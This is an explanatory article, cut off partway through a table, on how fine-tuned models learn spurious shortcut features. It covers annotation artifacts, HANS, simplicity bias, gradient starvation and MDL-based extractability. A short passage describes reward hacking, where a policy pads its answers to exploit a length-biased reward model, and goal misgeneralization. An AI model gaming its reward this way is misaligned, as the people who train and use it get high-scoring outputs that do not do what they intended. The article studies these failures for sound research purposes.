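# Spurious correlations in fine-tuning: how models trained on examples or rewards learn a shortcut feature

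## What is a spurious correlation, and how does fine-tuning teach one?

A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the examples a model learns from but not in general. A model that relies on one can do perfectly well in training and then fail on inputs that look almost the same. For example, a language model might be trained to continue film reviews. Each prompt opens with a rating that determines the tone, so the model must continue "8/10 review: ..." with praise and "3/10: ..." with complaints. Every training prompt follows one of these two patterns, so the word "review" appears in every prompt with a high rating and in none with a low one.

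Two rules now solve the task. The model can write praise when the rating is above 6/10, or it can ignore the number and write praise when the word "review" is there. Both rules give the same tone on every training prompt and on any new prompt of the same two types, so testing on held-out prompts from the same source can't distinguish them. They disagree on "3/10 review: ...", where the second rule produces praise for a film the reviewer hated, and on "9/10: ...", where it produces complaints about a film the reviewer loved.

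The task comes from *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* by Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), who trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on it. They added the word "review" deliberately, but ordinary data can contain the same kind of shortcut. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) shows a handful of film reviews in which every positive one ends with an exclamation mark. "Ends with an exclamation mark" and "recommends the film" then explain the labels equally well. A negative review that ends with an exclamation mark, such as a complaint about two wasted hours, would show that the first explanation is wrong.

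Most of the vocabulary for this comes from *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021), whose setup Cruz and colleagues adapted. The *target feature* is the property of the input that determines the right answer, here a rating above 6/10. A *spurious feature* accompanies the target feature in training but does not determine the answer, here the word "review". A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, so it works on the training data but fails where the correlation doesn't hold. The target and spurious features can each be present or absent, which gives four groups of prompts.

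| Group | Example | Right tone | Rating rule | "Review" rule | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | "8/10 review: ..." | praise | praise | praise | (1 − p)/2 |
| Neither | "3/10: ..." | complaint | complaint | complaint | (1 − p)/2 |
| Spurious-only | "3/10 review: ..." | complaint | complaint | praise (wrong) | p |
| Target-only | "9/10: ..." | praise | praise | complaint (wrong) | 0 |

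The *spurious-only rate*, p, measures how much evidence against the shortcut the training data contain. At p = 0, the two rules fit the training data equally well. At p = 0.05, the shortcut is still right on 95% of the training prompts, so a model that follows it has little training error left to remove.

Neither study trains on target-only prompts. Lovering and colleagues left them out to match earlier repair work, which had mostly tried to add cases where the misleading cue occurs alone. As a result, a model can handle every spurious-only prompt correctly and still have learned the wrong rule. For example, the rule "write praise if the rating is high *and* the word 'review' is there" fits all the training groups at any p, but it fails on "9/10: ...".

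### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

A language model gets most of its abilities from *pre-training*, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A pre-trained model does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that such a model, if asked for the capital of France, may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy instead of answering. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts the model to a particular purpose.

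In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers supply prompts (the input text) with correct responses, and each update raises the probability that the model gives to the next token of the correct response. In *reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning*, the model generates its own responses, each response gets a score called the *reward*, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. In RL, the model is called a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The reward may come from a *reward model*, a second network that developers train to score responses in place of a human judge, typically using people's choices between pairs of responses. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, the reward may come from a *verifier*, a program that accepts or rejects a response.

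Two algorithms for the update are common. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), samples actions from the current policy, estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected (its *advantage*), and shifts probability towards the better ones. It also clips the update, so that pushing a probability beyond a narrow band around its old value, say 20% either way, does not improve the training objective further. This keeps each step small. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the extra network that PPO trains to estimate the expected reward. Instead, it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

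A policy under enough pressure will drift towards whatever scores well, sensible or not. Many training runs therefore subtract a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the model that training started from. The quantity to maximise becomes, in Lambert's formulation,

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04. Some recent runs do without: *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves the penalty out and takes its reward from a rule-based verifier.

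When p = 0, neither supervised fine-tuning nor RL favours the rating rule over the "review" rule. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss depends only on the responses in the training set, and both rules fit those equally well. RL lets the model try different responses, but the prompts still come from a fixed dataset, and in the standard setup, as Lambert explains, a response has no influence on which prompt comes next. A model can sample a thousand continuations of "8/10 review: ..." without ever being given "9/10: ...". The KL penalty doesn't favour the rating rule either, because trainers compute it on the training prompts, where two policies that write the same text receive the same penalty. Which rule the model learns therefore depends on something outside the objective, and a large part of that is how easily the model can detect each feature after pre-training, called the feature's *extractability*.

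### Shortcuts in real datasets

The best-documented early cases come from *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. To build large datasets, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers' wording contained clues to the label. A quick way to contradict a sentence is to add "nobody" or "never", and a quick way to write an entailed one is to change "dog" to "animal", as the example in the workers' instructions did.

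These clues, called *annotation artifacts*, are often enough to predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It could not do inference without the premises, but it labelled 67% of the SNLI dataset correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On the more varied MultiNLI (MNLI), it scored about 53%, compared with 35%. They then split the SNLI test set by whether this classifier had succeeded. The best full inference model they tried scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. This gap makes the overall accuracy hard to trust as a measure of inference, though it doesn't quite prove that the model used the same clues, since examples without them may simply be harder. The problem is how often a word like "not" appears with the contradiction label across the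 dataset, even if each example is correctly labelled.

The same words still turn up in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), which lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model. Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't help much. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers do well on machine-written data too. It also found that a classifier trained on one language model's hypotheses works better on other language models' data than on SNLI, so different models seem to produce similar patterns.

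A blind classifier shows that a shortcut is available, but not whether models take it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests whether models use the *lexical-overlap heuristic*, which assumes entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. In the MNLI training set, 2,158 examples support this heuristic and 261 contradict it, so it is right on about 89% of the examples where it applies. The contradicting examples make up less than 0.1% of all 392,702 training examples. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, so a model could learn a second crude rule to handle them and still keep the first.

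McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, from templates for sentence pairs on which the heuristic fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". They fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained model from Google, on MNLI, and it got 84% on the ordinary test set. On HANS pairs with full overlap, it got 95% when the right answer was entailment and 16% when it wasn't, where chance is 50%. On plain swaps of subject and object ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"), it got 0%. Ignorance of grammar probably doesn't explain these failures, since other work had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and, unlike BERT, were nearly equally accurate whether or not the right answer was entailment.

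Adding 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training data brought BERT to around 100% on HANS. But when McCoy and colleagues left out the added examples in which a passive premise entailed the hypothesis, and kept those in which it didn't, BERT scored 0% on the missing kind, apparently because it had learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

BERT does rely on word overlap, but less than the 16% alone suggests. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) tested BERT on non-entailments with high word overlap. It scored 82.5% on those from MNLI but 12.9% on those from HANS. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, so some of the drop must come from unfamiliar sentences rather than from reliance on word overlap.

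*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups failures like these, many of them from computer vision, under the name *shortcut learning*. Earlier names for the problem include dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. The paper's examples include a network that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital from a metal token on the X-ray. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new data from the same distribution, but fails when the distribution changes. In a toy demonstration, a network trained to separate stars from moons learns their positions instead of their shapes, because the stars in the training images are always at the top right or bottom left. When the shapes are moved, the network does no better than guessing.

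A spurious feature can be subtler than a position or a word. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted correlations between labels and writing style or subject matter. In one test, they had a language model rewrite short texts so that formal or casual wording correlated with the text's emotion. BERT classified 89.1% of the texts correctly when the correlation held and 30.2% when they reversed it. Reversal is a harsh test because it makes the shortcut misleading rather than just useless, but the drop shows that BERT had picked up on style.

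### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) points out that people in the field often use the term "spurious correlation" without defining it. The cases above are of two different kinds. The word "review" has nothing to do with whether a film was good, so a model would be better if it ignored the word. But "not" matters a great deal to whether one sentence contradicts another, and a model that ignored it would be useless.

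Joshi and colleagues make the difference exact with two probabilities, both about what would happen to the right answer if one edited the input.

- The *probability of necessity* applies to inputs that have the feature and carry the label in question. It is the chance that the label would change if one replaced the feature with something else that fits.
- The *probability of sufficiency* applies to inputs that have neither the feature nor the label. It is the chance that putting the feature in would produce the label.

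They count a feature as spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient, and then sort spurious features by necessity. In the film task, deleting "review" from "8/10 review: ..." does not change the right response, which is still praise, and adding it to "3/10: ..." does not make praise the right response. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are therefore both zero, and the feature is *irrelevant*. Negation is *necessary but not sufficient*. Removing the "not" from a contradiction usually stops it from being one, but many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. Word overlap is also necessary but not sufficient, since changing the shared words in an entailed hypothesis will usually break the entailment.

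Under a strict reading of the definition, nearly everything in language is spurious, because context can undo the effect of almost any word. Joshi and colleagues admit this and suggest treating a feature as sound if its sufficiency is high enough. The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features is more useful, because the two call for different behavior from a model. For an irrelevant feature, one can take a *counterfactual pair*, two inputs that differ only in whether the spurious feature is present, and check that the model treats them alike. This test doesn't work for a necessary feature, since a good model *should* change its answer when the "not" is removed. One has to hold the feature fixed and vary the context instead, which introduces new words and grammar. These additional changes can cause confusion, as they did with HANS.

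It also affects what better data can achieve. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, only on high-overlap examples, with the labels balanced so that overlap didn't predict the label. The model still did badly on low-overlap examples, especially the entailments. When they ran the same experiment with a planted "!!" in place of overlap, accuracy hardly differed between examples with and without it. So results from planted, irrelevant cues, including the "review" task, cover only the simpler kind of spurious correlation. Most spurious correlations in natural language involve cues that are relevant to the label.

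### Wrong cue or wrong reward

A shortcut can enter in two places when a model learns from a reward. The two cases are easy to confuse because both produce a model that scores well but does the wrong thing.

In a *prompt-side* shortcut the reward is right and the policy responds to the wrong cue in the prompt. The film task is of this kind. Cruz and colleagues define the reward through the rating:

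R(x, y) = M(x + y) if the rating is above 6/10, and −M(x + y) otherwise,

where M scores how positive the prompt and response read together (they then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1). The word "review" appears nowhere in the formula. If the policy writes praise after "3/10 review: ...", it gets a low reward, as it should. The policy simply never faced such a prompt in training, or faced too few. Researchers speak of *goal misgeneralization* when a model competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

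In a *reward-side* shortcut, the reward itself is given for the wrong property of the response. Suppose the people who compared answers for a reward model mostly preferred the longer one, and the reward model learned to score longer answers higher. A policy that pads its answers then gets more reward on both training prompts and new ones. Lambert describes reward models as at best a proxy for what developers want, and lists length bias among the recurring problems of training with them. *Reward hacking* is the general term for getting high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

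A prompt-side shortcut shows up as a drop in reward when the policy is tested on prompts from the missing groups, and more training on those prompts pushes the policy away from the shortcut. A reward-side shortcut keeps the reward high, so someone has to judge the responses by other means to detect it. More training against the same reward tends to make the problem worse, though the KL penalty can slow this by limiting how far the policy moves.

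The separation is less clear in practice because reward models are also fine-tuned on labelled data. A reward model that favours length has learned a shortcut through supervised training on comparisons in which length and quality were correlated. RL then passes the mistake on to the policy. Even in the film task, M is a fine-tuned sentiment classifier and could in principle have artifacts of its own.

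## Why would a network prefer the shortcut when it could learn the real rule?

When several rules fit the training data equally well, as in the film task at p = 0, the data *underspecify* the task. Which rule the network learns then depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of its architecture and training procedure to produce some solutions rather than others. At p = 0.05 the rating rule fits the data strictly better, so the bias ought to matter less. Networks often keep the shortcut anyway, so a theory of shortcuts has to explain both cases.

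*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A classifier that looks only at colour gets most pictures right but fails on polar bears. It could be almost perfect if it used the animal's shape, but that requires a more complicated rule. Most theories of shortcut learning start from a contrast like this one, though they disagree about what makes a rule "easy" and how a network comes to learn the easy rule instead of the more accurate one.

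### Simplicity bias

Networks usually learn by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small random batch of examples. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of SGD and its variants to find simple rules. Researchers had mostly used it to explain why networks do well on new data, without defining "simple" precisely. Shah and colleagues defined a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as possible using that feature alone.

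They then built datasets in which features of different simplicity all predict the label. In one, each input has 50 coordinates, any one of which is enough for 100% accuracy. On the first coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut separates them. On each of the others, the two classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts.

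The trained networks used only the first coordinate. When Shah and colleagues shuffled its values across examples, the networks could no longer tell the classes apart, but shuffling the other 49 coordinates instead hardly changed the networks' outputs. The banded features weren't too hard to learn, since SGD learns five-band features quickly in practice. Networks trained on images of a handwritten digit above a photograph, where zero always came with a car and one with a truck, likewise relied only on the digit.

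In another version, noise limited the first coordinate to at most 95% accuracy, while the banded coordinates still gave 100%, but the networks relied on the first coordinate anyway. This is close to the film task at p = 0.05, and it shows that simplicity bias can lead a network to use a simpler feature even when a more complex one is more accurate.

It's harder to say what the result means for text, because nobody knows how many straight pieces "the rating is above 6/10" needs inside a language model. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because the field had no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous account, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

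### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which rule a network learns, but doesn't explain how training leads to that rule. One mechanism is *gradient starvation*. Once a network can classify an example using one feature, that example contributes little to learning any other.

The film task shows how this works if one turns it into classification. Let s be +1 if the prompt contains "review" and −1 if not, let t be +1 for a high rating and −1 for a low one, and let the label y equal t. A very simple classifier computes the score a·s + b·t, where training sets the weights a and b. The *margin* m is y times the score, so it is positive when the classifier is right and large when it is confidently right. The usual loss for this kind of task, the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes), is log(1 + e^(−m)), and each example pushes b upwards by an amount proportional to

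1 / (1 + e^m).

This expression, the error signal, is 0.5 at the start, when both weights are zero and so m = 0. Suppose the classifier learns the word first, and a reaches 4 while b is still near zero. At p = 0, every training prompt then has a margin of 4, and the error signal is 1/(1 + e^4), or about 0.018. The rating is still as good a predictor as before, but the gradient on its weight is about 28 times smaller than at the start. The loss has also fallen to about 0.018, so anyone watching the training curve would think training was complete.

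A few counterexamples change this considerably. At p = 0.05, the shortcut gives the wrong answer on the spurious-only prompts, and their error signal grows as a grows. If b is still zero, the two forces on a cancel when a = ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. The average push on b is then about 0.095, a fifth of its starting value, and half of it comes from the 5% of prompts that contradict the shortcut. This push doesn't fade as it would at p = 0, so the rating can still catch up, but slowly.

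The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes frequent features hindering the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues prove that when two features of different strength occur in the same examples, making the stronger one stronger *lowers* the network's final response to the weaker one. This goes further than the worked example, which is about the speed of learning rather than where training ends. The proof applies to a simplified setting with two classes, two weakly coupled features, and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

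They also showed the effect in a small network with 500 hidden units, trained on two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line separated the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard regularizers didn't restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on the size of the network's outputs did. This supports the explanation, because such a penalty stops one feature from increasing the margin until the error signal vanishes.

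Pezeshki and colleagues note that gradient starvation can help when new data contain the same dominant feature, because a network that ignores the weaker features is less likely to overfit.

### Large margins can favour the shortcut

Longer training doesn't remove the shortcut in the worked example at p = 0. The error signal never reaches exactly zero, so the weights keep changing. Mathematicians have proved that, when a straight boundary can separate the data, gradient training of a linear classifier converges to the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. In the worked example, that classifier weighs the word and the rating equally.

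Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that the preference for large margins is a cause of shortcut learning. In their setting, a stable feature predicts the label perfectly, while the shortcut only correlates with the label but takes larger values. Standard training still produces a model that depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. The model uses the shortcut wherever it works and memorises the examples where it fails. The final loss was around one billionth, so training had not got stuck short of a better solution.

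A toy case with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. For a linear classifier, maximizing the margin is equivalent to finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Suppose the stable feature is ±1 and the shortcut is ±10. The shortcut is wrong on ten training examples, and each of those ten also has a feature of size 10 that no other example has.

- Using the stable feature alone takes a weight of 1, so the squared weights add up to 1.
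- Using the shortcut takes a weight of only 0.1. The ten exceptions then start from a margin of −1 and each needs another 2, which a weight of 0.2 on its quirk provides. The squared weights add up to 0.01 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.41.

So using the shortcut and memorising ten exceptions takes smaller weights than using the rule that is always right. In the best solution, the shortcut supplies about 71% of the margin on ordinary examples and the stable feature supplies 29%. This solution classifies every training example correctly but gets any new exception wrong, because the two features then pull in opposite directions and there is no memorised quirk to offset the shortcut. With 25 or more exceptions in training, the stable feature contributes more than the shortcut.

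The argument matters for fine-tuning because large models can easily memorise a handful of exceptions. A model that gets every spurious-only training prompt right may have learned the rating rule, or it may have learned the "review" rule and memorised those prompts as exceptions.

Shah and colleagues' experiments seem to conflict with the convergence result. Their networks learned a boundary with a small margin, even though one that used all the features would have had a larger margin. Both findings can be true, since the convergence result holds for linear classifiers and Shah and colleagues trained nonlinear networks. But neither "networks maximise the margin" nor "networks learn the simplest boundary" covers every case.

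### A proof for a nonlinear network

Much of the theory above treats networks as if they were linear, which leaves out the part of training where a network builds its own features. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a real two-layer network from start to finish. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, a rule known as exclusive-or or XOR. The third value is the spurious feature, which agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. (Here λ plays roughly the part of p, except that the exceptions come from both classes.)

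The XOR rule is harder to learn because neither of its two values predicts anything alone, so a neuron must combine them to reduce the error. The third value, the spurious feature, is useful immediately, and LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the network's weight on it grows exponentially fast. The XOR weights initially grow at a similar proportional rate, but the spurious feature has a head start of a factor of about √d. In the second phase, which takes up most of training, the examples that fit the shortcut have large margins, so their error signals shrink and the XOR weights nearly stop growing. This is the same starvation effect, here in a network that learns its own features.

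The network gets as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if the third value were uninformative. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions.

The theorem applies only when exceptions are very rare, with λ shrinking towards zero as d grows. When λ stays constant, the weight on the shortcut stops growing once the margin reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), the same balance point as in the worked example, and the network may then learn XOR. In simulations with d = 100, the XOR weights stayed suppressed in a run with 10% exceptions, but when exceptions were common enough, several neurons learned the rule after about 500 steps. In a simplified model of a single neuron, the real feature always overtakes the shortcut eventually, at a rate proportional to 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This expression equals 0.28 for 5% exceptions and 0.09 for 1%, so the wait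 is about three times as long at 1%.

Even in the runs where the network learned XOR, some neurons specialised in XOR and others in the shortcut, and the shortcut neurons were still there at the end of training.

### When is there enough data to pay for the real rule?

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, leave the details of gradient descent aside and ask which rule gives the shortest description of the training labels. Their starting point is the principle of *minimum description length* (MDL). To send someone the labels in as few bits as possible, one can first send a rule and then the corrections it needs. For N examples, the total cost is

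L + N · c,

where L is the number of bits that describe the rule and c is the average number of bits per example needed to encode the labels given the rule. A shortcut has a small L and a larger c. The real rule has a larger L, but it saves bits on every example, so with enough examples it becomes the cheaper choice.

Suppose, for illustration, that the "review" rule takes 100 bits to describe and the rating rule takes 1,000. At p = 0.05, someone who knows only whether the word is present still needs about 0.24 bits per prompt to encode the right tone. The rating rule needs none, so it makes up for its extra 900 bits after 900/0.24, or roughly 3,800 prompts. At p = 0.01, it saves only 0.07 bits per prompt, and the switch to the rating rule comes after about 12,700 prompts. At p = 0, it saves nothing, so no amount of data would produce a switch.

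Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was at least 5 and the digit's colour was a spurious cue. They estimated L by adding up a network's extra loss as it learned to use a feature, so "simple" here means "learnable from few examples". (Researchers use a related measurement on pre-trained language models to predict which feature fine-tuning will pick up.) They then trained new networks on datasets of different sizes and noted where the networks switched from one feature to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

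More data doesn't always lead a network to the real rule. In another version of the task, the digit predicted the label only 85% of the time, and the colour had opposite meanings in two halves of the data. A small watermark, drawn from 50 patterns for each half, showed which half an image came from. A network that memorised the watermarks could decode the colour and beat the digit rule. With little data, this was too hard to learn, and the networks used the digit. With a lot of data, they switched to the watermarks, which would be useless on images from anywhere else.

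The close match between theory and experiment is impressive, but the networks had only two hidden layers, because each estimate of L requires training many networks from scratch. The compression account also doesn't easily explain the results on Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset, where networks kept relying on a feature that was 95% predictive although perfectly predictive ones were available. If the account is right, those networks should switch to a perfect feature once they have enough data.

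### Does noise in training help?

SGD estimates the gradient from small random batches, so its path is noisy. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that this noise works against shortcuts. They treat each training example as a player in a game, whose two strategies are to push the weights towards a part of the network that detects the real feature or towards a part that detects the shortcut. A player's payoff is the drop in its own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs spread to more examples. A little random switching keeps either strategy from dying out.

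Each example can push the network toward the shortcut or the real feature, and how well either strategy works depends on the other examples in the same batch. If the network computes each update from the whole dataset and most examples push toward the shortcut early on, an example that pushes toward the real feature is always outnumbered. Li and colleagues prove that all the examples then end up pushing toward the shortcut. In small random batches, however, examples that push toward the real feature are sometimes grouped together by chance. If they do better than a group of shortcut examples would, their strategy spreads and eventually takes over completely.

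These all-or-nothing theorems rest on strong assumptions, including squared-error loss and separate parts of the network for the two features. The experiment found a much smaller difference. On digit images whose colour matched the label 90% of the time, training on the full dataset gave 97.10% accuracy on ordinary test images, and training in batches of 128 gave 98.06%. Colour alone would give 90%, so both networks must have learned a good deal about the digits. The difference was clearer in the gradients, which grouped the images mainly by colour after full-dataset training and mainly by digit after batch training.

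LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also trained in batches, but it still relied on the shortcut. Their proof requires batches large enough to keep the noise small, so this is not a direct contradiction, but it does show that training in batches doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the real rule. The kind of noise also matters. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the images themselves, reliance on colour increased.

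### The optimizer matters, but not always in the same direction

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) found in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that whether an optimizer with less simplicity bias is less prone to shortcuts depends on the data. Several earlier papers had concluded that it should be, on the premise that simplicity bias causes shortcuts. Muon, a recent optimizer that is popular because it trains networks quickly, rescales the gradient matrix before each update so that all the directions in it have equal strength. In simplified linear networks, plain gradient descent learns features one after another, strongest first, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same rate.

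Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small image network on handwritten digits, each with one extra bright pixel whose position indicated the correct label. They then tested it on digits with the pixel missing or in the wrong place. With SGD, the network relied on the digit alone for much of training. With Muon, it began to use the pixel earlier, and by the end it followed the pixel more often than the digit when the two conflicted.

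Then they varied the brightness of the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD gave better accuracy on digits without it, because the digit was the stronger feature and SGD concentrated on it. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because it learned the digit at the same time as the stronger pixel feature. The pattern was similar when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, could also do worse than SGD. These comparisons use each network's *best* accuracy during training, and stopping at that point in practice would require test images without the spurious feature.

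The result also shows that "simple" is ambiguous. By Shah and colleagues' definition, a pixel in a fixed place is about as simple as a feature can be, and a handwritten digit is much more complex. Yet SGD favoured the digit when the pixel was faint. Its preference there depended on the strength of the feature in the data, which is closer to what Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem is about. Li and colleagues similarly attribute the early lead of the colour shortcut to colour accounting for 25% of the variation in their images, compared with 17% for digit class. A feature can be strong without being simple, or quick to learn without being either, so the theories sometimes make different predictions about the same data.

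### Pre-trained models and rewards

Most of these results concern classifiers that start from random weights. A language model starts fine-tuning with weights that encode a great deal about words and numbers, so a feature that would be hard to learn from scratch may be very easy to learn. Marty and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes the real rule easier to learn, which would let a model switch to it with less data. But pre-training can also make shortcuts easier to learn. The choice between them depends on the difference in difficulty, and only measurements on the pre-trained model can show how large that is.

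Another gap is that several of the theorems are about plain gradient descent or SGD, while developers usually train language models with Adam and increasingly with Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues note that a simplified version of Adam, like Muon, loses the strongest-first order of learning, at least in a very simple linear network.

None of the theories covers learning from a reward, and Li and colleagues say that theirs may not extend beyond supervised learning. In the worked example, the error signal depends only on how confidently the classifier gives the known right answer. In RL, it also depends on which responses the model samples, so a feature could receive too little gradient for different reasons.

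## Can one predict which feature supervised fine-tuning will use?

Lovering and colleagues proposed predicting which feature a model will rely on after fine-tuning by measuring how hard each feature is for the pre-trained model to detect. They started from two lines of research that seemed to contradict each other. One uses *probing classifiers*, or probes, which researchers train to read a property of a text from a language model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes the text). Probes can recover who did what to whom in a sentence from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. The other line uses challenge sets such as HANS, where a fine-tuned BERT relied on word overlap instead. If BERT represents who did what to whom, and some training examples contradict the word-overlap rule, why does it still follow that rule?

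They answer that both features are present after pre-training, but one is much easier to find. Testing this requires a measure of how easy a feature is to find, and a probe's accuracy is a poor one.

### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020) show in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* that a probe's accuracy can reveal little about what a model encodes. They trained probes on ELMo, an early pre-trained language model, to predict each word's part of speech. For comparison, they trained the same probes to predict tags that had been randomly assigned to each word in the vocabulary. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was 93.7% accurate on parts of speech and 96.3% accurate on the random tags. A large enough probe can predict the random tags by memorising which tag goes with each word.

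Minimum description length (MDL) measures both how accurately a model can predict labels and how much effort it takes to reach that accuracy. In the communication problem behind MDL, Alice and Bob both have the texts, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible.

1. Alice sends the labels for a small first block, such as 0.1% of the data, without compressing them. With two possible labels, each costs 1 bit.
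2. Alice and Bob each train a classifier on the labels sent so far. They use the same starting weights and random seed, so they end up with identical classifiers.
3. Alice uses the classifier's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the classifier gave probability q costs −log₂ q bits, which is about 0.01 bits at 99%, 1 bit at 50% and 3.3 bits at 10%.
4. They train again on everything sent so far, which is now about twice as much, and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

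The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1 | texts of block i + 1),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the classifier trained on the first i blocks. In practice, nobody sends anything. Researchers train the classifiers and add up their losses. The total is roughly the area under the learning curve, which plots the loss on new examples against the number of training examples. On the part-of-speech task it came to 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones, so MDL ranks the two tasks the right way round.

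Suppose that 2,000 prompts have labels for whether they contain the word "review". The classifier guesses until it has seen 125 labels, and from then on gives the right label a probability of 99%. The cost is 125 bits for the first part and 1,875 × 0.0145 for the rest, or about 152 bits. If it needs 1,000 labels to learn to recognise a high rating equally well, the cost is about 1,015 bits. The two classifiers end up equally accurate, but the rating takes almost seven times as many bits. (These numbers are invented.)

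One can also compute MDL by explicitly counting the bits needed to encode the classifier's weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the block-by-block method gives much tighter estimates, and that these estimates track performance on new data better.

Lovering and colleagues changed one thing about the method. Voita and Titov kept the language model fixed and trained only a probe on top, but Lovering and colleagues let all the model's weights change. Their MDL therefore measures how quickly a model learns a feature *on its own* in fine-tuning, and they wanted to know if this predicts what the model does when two features are available together. They defined the *relative extractability* of the target feature as

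MDL(spurious) / MDL(target).

A value above 1 means the target feature is easier to learn than the spurious one. In the invented example, the value is 152/1,015, or 0.15.

Cruz and colleagues tested the same ideas with a reward in place of labels, and split the prediction into two hypotheses. The *extractability hypothesis* is that a model relies more on features that are easier to extract. The *evidence hypothesis* is that a model relies less on the spurious feature when more training examples contradict it. Together they imply that the harder the target feature is to extract, the higher the spurious-only rate, p, must be before the model adopts the target feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) makes a similar distinction between a feature's *predictivity* and its *availability*.

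### The test with number sequences

Lovering and colleagues first tried this on artificial data, where they could control every feature. Each input was a sequence of ten numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, and there were four target features. The examples below are shortened to five numbers.

| Target feature | Example | MDL(target), thousands of bits | Relative extractability |
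|---|---|---|---|
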